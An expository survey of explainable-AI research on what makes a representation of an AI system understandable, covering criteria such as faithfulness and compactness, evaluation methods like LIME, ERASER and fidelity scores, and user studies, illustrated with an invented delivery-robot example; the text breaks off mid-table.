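# What makes a representation of an AI system understandable to people

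## What a representation is and how criteria for a good one are tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), or interpretable machine learning, is the branch of computer science that tries to describe AI systems in a form people can understand. Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can work out the behaviour just by reading these numbers, so researchers build a separate representation of the system, such as a list of rules, a diagram, a set of highlighted features or a paragraph of text. Much of the debate in the field is about what makes a representation good.

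People want representations when test scores leave out something they care about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) attributes the need for representations to "incompleteness", meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from a system. They therefore cannot test for all of it, so they check whether the system's reasoning is sound instead.

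### Agents, policies and abstractions

An agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its state, which is the information that describes its situation, and the action leads to a new state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action, π(a|s). In reinforcement learning,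 the agent learns by trial and error a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. A trajectory is the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took.

In an invented example, a delivery robot works on a 5-by-5 grid of floor cells. It starts at the drop-off point in one corner, fetches a parcel from the opposite corner and brings it back. Its state is the cell it is in and whether it is carrying the parcel, so there are 25 × 2 = 50 states. It has six actions: a step in each of four directions, picking up and putting down. The corners are eight steps apart, so the shortest run takes 18 actions: eight steps out, one to pick up, eight steps back and one to put down. This robot takes 20 because, when it is carrying the parcel at the centre of the grid, it steps away from the drop-off point and goes round, which adds two steps. In every other state it chooses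 a sensible action.

The whole policy fits in a table of 50 rows, each with one state and one action. The table is complete and correct, and finding out what the robot does in one state takes one lookup. Lipton distinguishes this kind of ease from being able to grasp the whole model at once. A very large decision tree needs only one path from root to leaf for each prediction, yet no person can hold the whole tree in mind. The robot's table is also hard to grasp as a whole. Nothing in entries like "column 3, row 2, carrying: left" indicates an errand, and the one odd row looks like the other 49. Even this small table would grow to 500 rows if the robot had a battery gauge with ten levels, and then to 12,500 if a second robot could stand in any cell.

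For large problems, engineers use a neural network to compute the action from the state instead of storing a table. Even the toy robot's policy would be harder to understand in that form. A network with three inputs (column, row, carrying or not), 16 hidden units and six outputs has 166 adjustable numbers, more than three times the number of rows in the table, and no single number need correspond to a state or a rule.

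Most readers would do better with a two-rule summary: "without the parcel, move closer to it and pick it up; with it, move closer to the drop-off and put it down". The rules don't specify which of two equally short steps the robot takes. If either counts as agreement, the summary matches the policy in 49 of the 50 states. The summary is short because it uses abstraction, a mapping that merges detailed cases into fewer groups and drops the differences within each group. Here, the 25 states without the parcel form one group and the 25 with it form another, and steps in four compass directions become "closer". The detour at the centre was a difference within the second group, so the summary omits it too.

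Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish a description of an algorithm from its effect on a reader. They define an interpretation as a function that takes a learning algorithm and its data and returns a representation of the algorithm's logic. The explanation is what a person comes to understand through that representation, and they expect two people to understand the same representation differently. Even if the two rules match the robot, whether they help depends on who is reading and what question that reader has. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they aim to explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action. For the robot, those would be what it does in general, why this morning's run took 20 actions, and why it turned away at the centre. The two rules explain only the policy.

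### Published lists of criteria

Around 2016, many researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton argued that the term covered several distinct ideas. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the entire model at once or work through all its calculations in reasonable time. Another is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it has been proven to reach a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations, such as a verbal justification or a similar past case, give useful information without showing how the model works.

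Lipton was sceptical of the common practice of declaring whole families of models interpretable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The intuitive meanings of a model's weights can also be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

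Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to discover the criteria from data. They imagined a matrix with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Statistical methods could then identify the factors that matter. Since filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application, they offered hypotheses about these factors in the meantime. The hypotheses describe explanations in terms of cognitive chunks, which are groups of items that a person handles as one. They proposed that the chunks' form (such as raw pixels or the concept "chair"), number, "level of compositionality" and interactions matter, as does how well people cope with any uncertainty in them.

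Two later lists came from large literature reviews. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew twelve properties of a good explanation, the "Co-12", from earlier conceptual work and used them to classify the tests in 361 papers. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that introduced automated measures, merged the measures into 41 groups and sorted the groups under seven criteria.

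Four criteria most directly affect whether a person can understand an agent through a representation: faithfulness (whether it is true to the system), compactness (how little the reader must take in), fit with concepts the reader already has, and hierarchy (whether it has levels, so that each unit breaks down into smaller ones). The names used in published work match these criteria only roughly.

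| List | Faithfulness | Compactness | Fit with human concepts | Hierarchy | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | none | simulatability | decomposability | none | algorithmic transparency, post-hoc explanation |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | none | number of chunks | form of chunks | level of compositionality | interactions between chunks, uncertainty |
| Nauta and colleagues | correctness, completeness | compactness | covariate complexity | composition (in part) | consistency, continuity, contrastivity, confidence, context, coherence, controllability |
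| Dembinsky and colleagues | fidelity | parsimony | parsimony (in part) | none | plausibility, coverage, continuity, consistency, efficiency |

The same word can mean different things in different rows. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean truth to the model's actual reasoning. Nauta and colleagues use it for a test of how often an explanation and the model give the same output, which they classify under completeness. The narrower usage is safer. Fidelity is then a score for agreement in behaviour, and faithfulness is the broader property, which may also concern the data or the internal computation.

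Several of the remaining criteria describe the explanation method more than its reader. Consistency means that the same input always gets the same explanation, continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, and efficiency is mostly computing time. Contrastivity and controllability apply when explanation is a conversation, in which someone asks why the robot went left and not right, and then asks follow-up questions. Coherence and plausibility concern how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe, and a false explanation can agree with those beliefs too.

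Hierarchy is the least covered of the four. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe how part of an explanation can define a new unit from raw ones and then use that unit, which limits how much a person must process at a time. Nauta and colleagues mention abstractions only as one aspect of composition, their name for format and organisation. The only automated test they list for composition measures how closely a generated explanation resembles real samples, which is unrelated to hierarchy. Dembinsky and colleagues leave composition out because they consider it unmeasurable. Claims that hierarchy helps people understand a system therefore need to be tested in experiments with people, since there is no accepted score for it.

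### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the scheme that most of the field still uses to classify such experiments. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for examining explanations, uses the scheme to classify its own study with domain experts.

The level of testing that needs the fewest resources involves no people. A researcher computes a numerical proxy, a quantity assumed to track understanding. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) counts the non-zero coefficients of a linear model or the nodes of a tree, on the grounds that human judgements are nearly impossible to standardise across kinds of model. It compares counts only within one family of models, which is sensible because nobody knows how many coefficients are as hard to understand as one node. On such a count, the robot's two rules score much better than its 50-row table.

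The next level gives people a simplified task. The participants can be members of the public, which keeps costs down. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in an input for the system to give a different output. In a prediction test they see an explanation and an input and say what the system will do, whether or not the system is right to do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, writes the score as a difference:

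P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The subtraction matters because people can often guess. Suppose people who know only that the robot delivers parcels predict its action correctly in 35 of the 50 states, while people who have read the two rules do so in 49. The rules' score is then 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28, whereas a test without a comparison group would have given 0.98.

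At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, or pupils use a homework-hint system and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim's baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. For an engineer, the real task is often to repair something, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* scores an explanation by the probability that someone fixes an error with it minus the probability without it.

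In the robot example, results can differ widely between levels. Suppose a supervisor has to find out why deliveries take 20 actions. The two rules score best on the count and do very well on the prediction test, but they are useless for this job and may do harm, because a robot that followed them would need only 18 actions. The table scores very badly on the count, but the supervisor could find the answer in it by patiently tracing the run.

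A proxy therefore needs validation. Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be understandable, for methods too immature for a user study, and for cases where such a study would be unethical. In practice, researchers have been less strict. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third of them offered only individual examples that looked convincing. About 22% ran a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall.

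Two studies from 2026 checked common proxies against people, and the proxies did badly in both. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) used standard proxies to score eight variants of Shapley values, a technique that divides a model's output among its input features. Then 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with the explanations and some without. No variant reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but three raised the odds of a more confident answer by roughly half. The proxies also failed to identify the clear explanations. Participants found three variants confusing, and each of these had the best score on a different proxy: sparsity (few features carry most of the weight), stability under small changes to the input, and a deletion test (how quickly the model loses certainty when the top-ranked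 features are removed). The study covers risk models for tabular data, and the results may differ for images or text.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that show how an input would have to change for the model to give another answer. The study compared 167 participants' ratings of 85 explanations with seven automated scores. Over all 85, one score correlated modestly with rated quality (r = 0.31) and the other six almost not at all. The direction of the correlations also varied with the subject. For a model that classed mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people preferred explanations that altered fewer features. For one that predicted obesity levels, they preferred explanations that covered more of the features important to the model. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could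 reliably detect only large correlations. It also measured people's opinions of the explanations, and someone can be satisfied with an explanation and still predict the system's behavior wrongly.

The simplified tasks also need checking, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A newer variant gives the tasks to a language model instead of people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes 200 tests in which a language model reads a representation of a fitted statistical model and answers questions about it, such as what output a given input produces. The pass rate serves as an interpretability score. This is reasonable when the intended reader is an AI agent, as in that work. But the score is only a proxy for whether people would understand the representation, since a language model that can handle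 a 20-feature problem doesn't have the limits of a person's working memory.

Proxies are still useful, and not only because user studies are expensive. Small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than any group of participants could judge. Nauta and colleagues also report the objection that user studies favour simple explanations that match expectations over methods that reflect the network more closely. This objection is decisive for faithfulness. If a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, highlights an odd region, the model may be flawed or the map may be wrong, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the map cannot tell which. Finding out requires comparing the explanation with the system, as the check against all 50 states does for the robot's two rules. Compactness, concept fit and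 hierarchy, however, matter because of how they affect readers, and a count of rules or levels is only a guess about that effect until someone has tested readers.

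## Faithfulness to data, behaviour and computation

A representation can be faithful to the data a system receives, to the outputs it produces, or to the computation that turns the data into outputs. Rosenfeld and Richardson define faithfulness as how closely the logic of a representation resembles that of the algorithm. This definition covers only the computation, but many tests described as tests of faithfulness measure something else.

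A representation can be faithful to a system's behaviour but not to its computation. Suppose a neural network controls the delivery robot, and an engineer records the robot's action in each of the 50 states. The resulting table matches the robot's behaviour perfectly, but it is a false account of the computation, because the network does not store a table and look up actions in it. The network therefore has no row that an engineer could edit to correct the odd action at the centre of the grid.

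### How simplified inputs change an explanation

Many explanation methods start by re-describing the input in simpler terms. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, examined this step, which they think researchers too often leave at its default settings. Their main example is LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions. LIME divides an input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, patches of an image or ranges of a number. It creates variants of the input by switching off some of the parts, records the original model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. It then reports the linear model's coefficients as the influences of the parts.

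LIME can easily remove a word from a text, since most text models accept a shorter sentence. Most models of tables and images can't process an input with missing parts, so LIME needs a substitute for removal. For a numerical feature, it divides the scale into ranges and records a 1 if a variant's value falls in the same range as the original, and a 0 otherwise. This discards differences within the original's range and differences among all values outside it. If the ranges are split at 40 and 80 and the original value is 70, then 45 and 70 are both recorded as 1, and 0 and 100 are both recorded as 0.

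In an invented example, a model flags every food with more than 60 g of sugar per 100 g, and someone asks why it flagged one with 65 g. The method tries ten variants, with 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 g. Because sugar is the only feature, the coefficient is the share of variants flagged inside the range minus the share flagged outside it.

| Range containing 65 g | Flagged inside | Flagged outside | Reported influence |
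|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 g | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 | +0.17 |
| 30 to 70 g | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | −0.25 |
| 60 g or more | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | +1.00 |

Every row uses the same model, food and variants, but the sugar content appears to be a weak reason for the flag, a reason against it, or the whole reason, depending on the cuts.

By default, LIME cuts at the quartiles, so that each range holds a quarter of the data. These cuts don't depend on the model's outputs, so Sokol and Flach recommend using a decision tree to place them where the outputs change. They compared the two approaches on four datasets by measuring how mixed the target values were within each box, or combination of ranges. On a dataset of Boston house prices, a tree needed 80 boxes to do better than quartile cuts that produced 441. On a diabetes dataset, it needed 224 boxes to do better than quartile cuts that produced 428. The comparison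 used the datasets' true labels instead of a model's predictions, so it doesn't measure how much explanations of a real model would improve.

Good cuts are not enough, because the choice of variants matters too. For two features, and a linear model without a constant term, Sokol and Flach's result amounts to a pair of equations:

θ₁ + a·θ₂ = ȳ₁

b·θ₁ + θ₂ = ȳ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the reported influences. ȳ₁ is the model's average output over the variants that share the original's range on feature 1, and a is the fraction of those variants that also share its range on feature 2. In the second line, ȳ₂ and b are the same quantities with the features swapped. If both averages are 0.5 and both fractions are 1/2, each feature gets an influence of 0.33. If more variants are added that lower b to 1/3 but leave the averages the same, the influences become 0.30 and 0.40. The second feature then looks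 more important, although the model has not changed. Sokol and Flach warn that someone could manipulate an explanation in this way.

To remove a patch from an image, LIME fills it with the patch's average colour. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability, split it into 11 patches and covered all but one. Black lowered the probability to 15%, and a random colour for each patch lowered it to 56%. With average colours it was still 78%, because the result was a blurred version of the same picture. They repeated the test on many photographs with 5 to 40 patches. Average colours hid less than any other colouring they tried, and the gap grew as the patches shrank, since a small patch is already nearly uniform in colour.

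When a covered patch of an image still looks like the original, the linear model can reproduce the classifier's outputs accurately and still mislead, because the patch is described as removed when it effectively isn't. Sokol and Flach use this to question a famous demonstration in which LIME's results suggested that a classifier told wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. The average colour of a snowy patch is off-white, so covering it with that colour leaves something that still looks like snow. On its own, though, this fault would make snow seem less important than it was, so it doesn't overturn the original conclusion.

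### Fidelity to behaviour

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, apply fidelity, the score for agreement in behaviour, to representations that can make decisions themselves, such as rule lists. For an agent with policy π, and a representation that permits the set of actions R(s) in state s, the score over N states is

fidelity = (number of states in which π(s) is in R(s)) / N

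The delivery robot's two-rule summary ("move closer" to the parcel, then to the drop-off) matches the robot's policy in 49 of 50 states, a fidelity of 98%. Over one delivery, it permits 19 of the robot's 20 actions, or 95%. The scores differ because the robot always starts at the drop-off and follows a fixed policy, so it visits only 20 states in a delivery. The other 30 count towards the first score but never come up in normal work.

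Both scores look excellent, but averaging hides the detour at the centre, the one step the supervisor is looking for. If we count whole deliveries instead, the rules reproduce none of them, because every delivery includes the detour. A list of the states where the summary and the robot differ, which here has one entry, would be more useful than any of the three scores.

Fidelity also favours vague summaries. For example, the looser summary "walk until you reach the parcel and pick it up; then walk until you reach the drop-off and put it down" permits a step in any direction, so it agrees with the robot in all 50 states, including the detour. It scores 100%, higher than the more informative rules.

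One remedy is to reduce the representation to a single action in each state. The original rules permit two actions in 32 of the states and one in the other 18. A reader who chose at random between permitted actions would be right in 33.5 states on average, or 67%. With the looser summary, a reader choosing at random among four directions would be right in 14, or 28%. The original rules then score higher than the looser summary, as they should. A fidelity score therefore means little without a report of which states it covers and how many actions the representation permits in each.

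### Testing claims about computation

Fidelity is not enough, because two systems can produce the same outputs by reasoning differently, as the table copied from the robot's network shows. Jacovi and Goldberg list the contrary assumption, that systems with the same outputs reason in the same way, among those behind existing tests, without endorsing it. A fidelity test can still disprove a claim, since a complete and correct account of a computation would yield the same outputs, and any mismatch therefore reveals an error in the account.

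Interventions provide more direct evidence. The tester removes or replaces something that the explanation marks as important, and checks whether the output changes as it should. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turns this test into two widely used scores for text models. The explanation here is a rationale, a set of words from the input that supposedly led to the prediction. Both scores use the probability that the model gives its predicted answer. This probability is m(x) on the full text x, m(x without r) after deleting the rationale r, and m(r) when the model receives only the rationale.

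comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model became less certain without those words, and low sufficiency, meaning that the words were nearly enough by themselves. Suppose a model answers "forest" to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.9. The probability falls to 0.3 without the rationale and to 0.8 with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency 0.1, both good results. When a method gives every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues calculate each measure using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale, then average the results.

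Both scores test only which words the output depends on. To learn what the network did with those words, researchers have to intervene on components inside it.

### Plausibility, and faithfulness by degrees

*ERASER* also contains rationales marked by people, so DeYoung and colleagues could compare how well an explanation agrees with people and how faithful it is to the model. One method they tested used attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weight different words as it processes a text. Attention agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven, so the words people would have chosen were often not the ones that most affected the model's output. For film reviews, attention scored 0.42 for agreement with people and 0.13 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.28 and 0.19.

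Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation, may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a heat map highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People quickly learn to trust the model only when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, whether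 as ratings of explanations or as human-marked "correct" rationales. A model can be right for reasons that nobody would have chosen, and when it is wrong, an explanation should expose the reasons.

They apply the same standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. DeYoung and colleagues treat one such design as faithful by construction. In this design, one network selects some words, and a second makes its prediction from those words alone. We therefore know which words the second network received, but not why the first network selected them or how the second used them.

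Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. Around 2020, many papers used such counterexamples to show that one method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive and called for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space.

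Grading by region suits the robot well. The supervisor can act on a graded judgement such as "reliable everywhere except at the centre with the parcel", but not on the 98%. However, someone has to find the unreliable region first. Checking 50 states is easy, but no one can check every situation a large system might meet.

### Soundness and completeness

A representation can fall short by containing something false or by leaving something out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) calls a representation sound if it contains "nothing but the truth" and complete if it contains "the whole truth". The robot's two rules cover every state, so they are a complete description of its choices at that level of detail, but they are unsound at the centre. The statement "at the centre with the parcel, it turns away from the drop-off" is sound but incomplete, because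 it covers only one state in 50.

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in a study of a music recommender. The recommender picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs using 100 decision trees. The most sound explanations showed a sample of these trees. A less sound version showed a single tree trained to copy the combined output of all 100, so it approximated the recommender's behaviour but misdescribed its computation. The least sound version showed a tree with only one feature, such as loudness. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners they showed and whether they included the system's confidence and an overview of the whole process.

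Seventeen people without a computing background received one of four combinations, listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had picked each one. The researchers scored their understanding from 0 to 10.

Most people given explanations of medium soundness and medium completeness scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that combination to work best. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the most sound and most complete explanations. The two groups with high completeness named more of the features that the system used (5.5 per person on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). People given high soundness without high completeness did badly. They studied the complicated trees at length and neglected the rest. The three lowest trust scores came from people given low-soundness explanations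 with one-feature trees, and one of them couldn't see why the system kept going back to loudness.

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that designers who must simplify should give up soundness before completeness. Their study had only four or five people in each group, so the evidence is tentative. The advice also suits a music listener better than a supervisor looking for a fault, who needs to know where the description is false. How detail is presented may matter as much as how much is included. In the user study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, detailed explanations shown all at once did not consistently beat summaries. People who could open the details step by step took in more at a similar mental load.

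### Conflicting scores and unrealistic inputs

The main objection to faithfulness scores is that they conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a small model with four features to prove the point. Its output is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They compared three explanations, each of which gives every feature an importance number, and used the top two features as the rationale. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness they calculated infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the importance numbers predict and the change that actually occurs:

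infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of importance numbers, f is the model and I is a random change to the input x. In this example, this change removes one feature.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
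| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one of the three scores because the features interact. Feature 1 matters most when the others are present, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. If the contributions added up, the first explanation would do best on all three scores. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted that heat maps rely on the assumption that features contribute independently, which is routinely false in neural networks.

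Shanklin and colleagues reply that the scores test different claims, and that the choice of score should depend on the claim someone uses the explanation to make. Comprehensiveness tests "the prediction depended on these words", sufficiency tests "these words were enough", and infidelity tests "the output would change by this much". They tried this approach on the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The legal setting justified some choices in the evaluation and left others open. The reply is convincing, but limited, because an auditor with several defensible scores can still pick one that makes the explanation look more faithful.

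Interventions can also produce inputs unlike anything the system normally receives. If half the pixels in a photograph are blacked out, the model's confidence may fall because the picture looks nothing like the training data, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that an absurdly wrong heat map, Fake-CAM, outscored leading methods on existing metrics. It concludes that later refinements haven't removed the underlying weakness.

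*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes altering the pixels so that the classifier receives a valid alternative image. This makes the inputs more realistic, but the score depends on the chosen alternative, much as LIME's results depended on the covering colour. Infidelity also depends on the chosen change, I. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that using random noise for I tests robustness to noise, while changing only a few features tests the effect of removing them.

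*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations by comparing models that perform about equally well. Such models may rely on different features, so their explanations can differ without being wrong. If the explanations for two models have different top features, the test checks whether each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This is a modest requirement, and the test still involves altering inputs, but it catches explanations that have no connection to the particular model.

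None of these replies has settled the matter for language models. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as widely adopted. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model, and validating the tests remains an open problem.

Agents have one advantage in fidelity tests, which is that a tester with a simulator can put an agent into a situation that could really occur and watch what it does next. All 50 of the robot's states are possible, even the 30 off its usual route, since someone could set it down in any cell with or without the parcel. Tests of this kind don't need unrealistic inputs such as images with blacked-out pixels or half-deleted sentences. The problem of unrealistic inputs returns when the tester deletes lines from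 a language-model agent's record to find out which part of the situation caused an action.

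## Compactness and what it costs in faithfulness

Most people who wanted to know what the delivery robot does would rather read the two rules than the 50-row table, even though the table reproduces its behaviour without an error. The rules are more compact but slightly less faithful, because they leave out the detour at the centre of the grid. To work out how much faithfulness a representation loses by being more compact, researchers need a measure of size. They use several, which can give conflicting results.

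### Measures of size

The simplest measures of compactness are counts. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that for rule-based models, researchers usually count the rules, the conditions in each rule, or the conditions in the whole model. For linear models they count the features. Another count is the number of new concepts, which are terms that a representation defines and then uses. This count matters a good deal in the experiments below.

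Description length measures a model's size and its errors on one scale, in bits. It is the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model. A very short model that makes many errors can therefore have a longer total description than a more detailed model, because the total includes the corrections to those errors.

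Another measure is how many bits a representation retains about the situation it describes. If the robot's 50 states are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The two rules only distinguish the 25 states without the parcel from the 25 with it, so they retain 1 bit.

| Measure | 50-row table | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 50 | 2 |
| Conditions in each rule | 3 (column, row, carrying or not) | 1 (carrying or not) |
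| New concepts | none | "closer", for a reader who doesn't know it |
| Bits retained about the state | 5.6 | 1 |
| Description length of the exact policy | 129 bits | 39 bits, plus the rules themselves |

The last row of the table is calculated as follows. With six possible actions, each row of the robot's table takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so all 50 rows take 129. The two rules permit two different steps in 32 of the states. In 31 of these, one extra bit specifies which step the robot takes. In the remaining state, the centre, the robot takes neither. Correcting this takes 5.6 bits to identify the state and 2.6 to name the action. The corrections total 39 bits, including about 8 to describe the detour correctly.

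The rules therefore win if they take fewer than 90 bits to write down. In ordinary English, the version quoted earlier takes 848 bits (106 characters at 8 bits each), several times the size of the table. The rules are short only for someone who already knows what "parcel", "pick up" and above all "closer" mean. If the drop-off is at column 1, row 1 and the parcel is at column 5, row 5, a reader who knows only columns and rows needs "closer" spelled out as "right if the column is below 5", "up if the row is below 5", and so on. The same instructions then take six rules with 14 conditions in total.

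The 1-bit figure also depends on the vocabulary used for predictions. A reader who knows only that the robot has the parcel can predict that it will move "closer to the drop-off", but to turn this into "left" or "down", the reader also needs the robot's position, which the grouping dropped.

A short description can also be hard to use even when the reader knows every word. Fürnkranz and colleagues give an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, a route that takes every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. Few drivers could follow this route, even though its description fits in one sentence.

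### Working memory and chunks

Compactness matters because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of working memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. An item can be a chunk, which is several things remembered as one. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember, but someone who recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA in them has only three items to keep in mind.

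The limit applies to what a person must hold in mind at one time, so it doesn't set a maximum length for a document. This is why the robot's table is easy to consult row by row but hard to grasp as a whole.

What counts as a chunk depends on the reader. A chess expert can rebuild a position after a brief look by remembering familiar groups of pieces, while a novice has to memorise each piece separately. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines compactness by whether an algorithm's behaviour forms a single concept for the person concerned. On this definition, a language model that ranks posts by how factual they sound is compact, even though it has billions of parameters.

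They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ordering political posts on social media. Each participant studied a feed ordered by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Some non-compact algorithms were simple to program, such as one that ranked posts by writing quality or its reverse, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median. Participants were right 85% of the time about algorithms that were compact, used concepts that came readily to mind, and applied those concepts as a person would. For all the others, the average was 54%, barely better than guessing, and none exceeded 62%.

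This is good evidence that technical size is a poor guide to what people can understand. It is weaker evidence about how long an explanation should be, since the participants saw only rankings, not explanations. Compactness also had no measurable effect without the other two properties, and Popowski and colleagues decided themselves which algorithms counted as compact.

### Experiments with rule lists

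To find out which kinds of size make an explanation harder for readers, researchers have to vary them one at a time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and its follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), did this with lists of rules about aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The rules recommended food in one version and medicine in the other, with the same logical structure. A typical rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The rules stayed on the screen, next to a dictionary that listed, for example, which foods were grains.

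The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control three kinds of complexity. The first was size, which covered the length of the list (2 to 10 lines) and of each recommendation (2 or 5 terms). The second was how often the same input condition appeared. The third was the number of intermediate concepts (1 to 5), which were combinations of conditions that recurred in the list. In the explicit version, a separate line named each combination and later lines used the name, while the implicit version repeated the full combination wherever the list needed it.

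Narayanan and colleagues set only one task, verification, in which participants checked whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules. Lage and colleagues added simulation, in which participants made the recommendation themselves, and a counterfactual task, in which they decided whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation suited the alien. The first study recruited 600 people online and kept 452, and the second recruited 900 and kept 367. The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who took far too long over one question.

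The table gives the estimated extra seconds per answer, with the food version first and the medicine version second.

| Change to the rule list | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
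| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |

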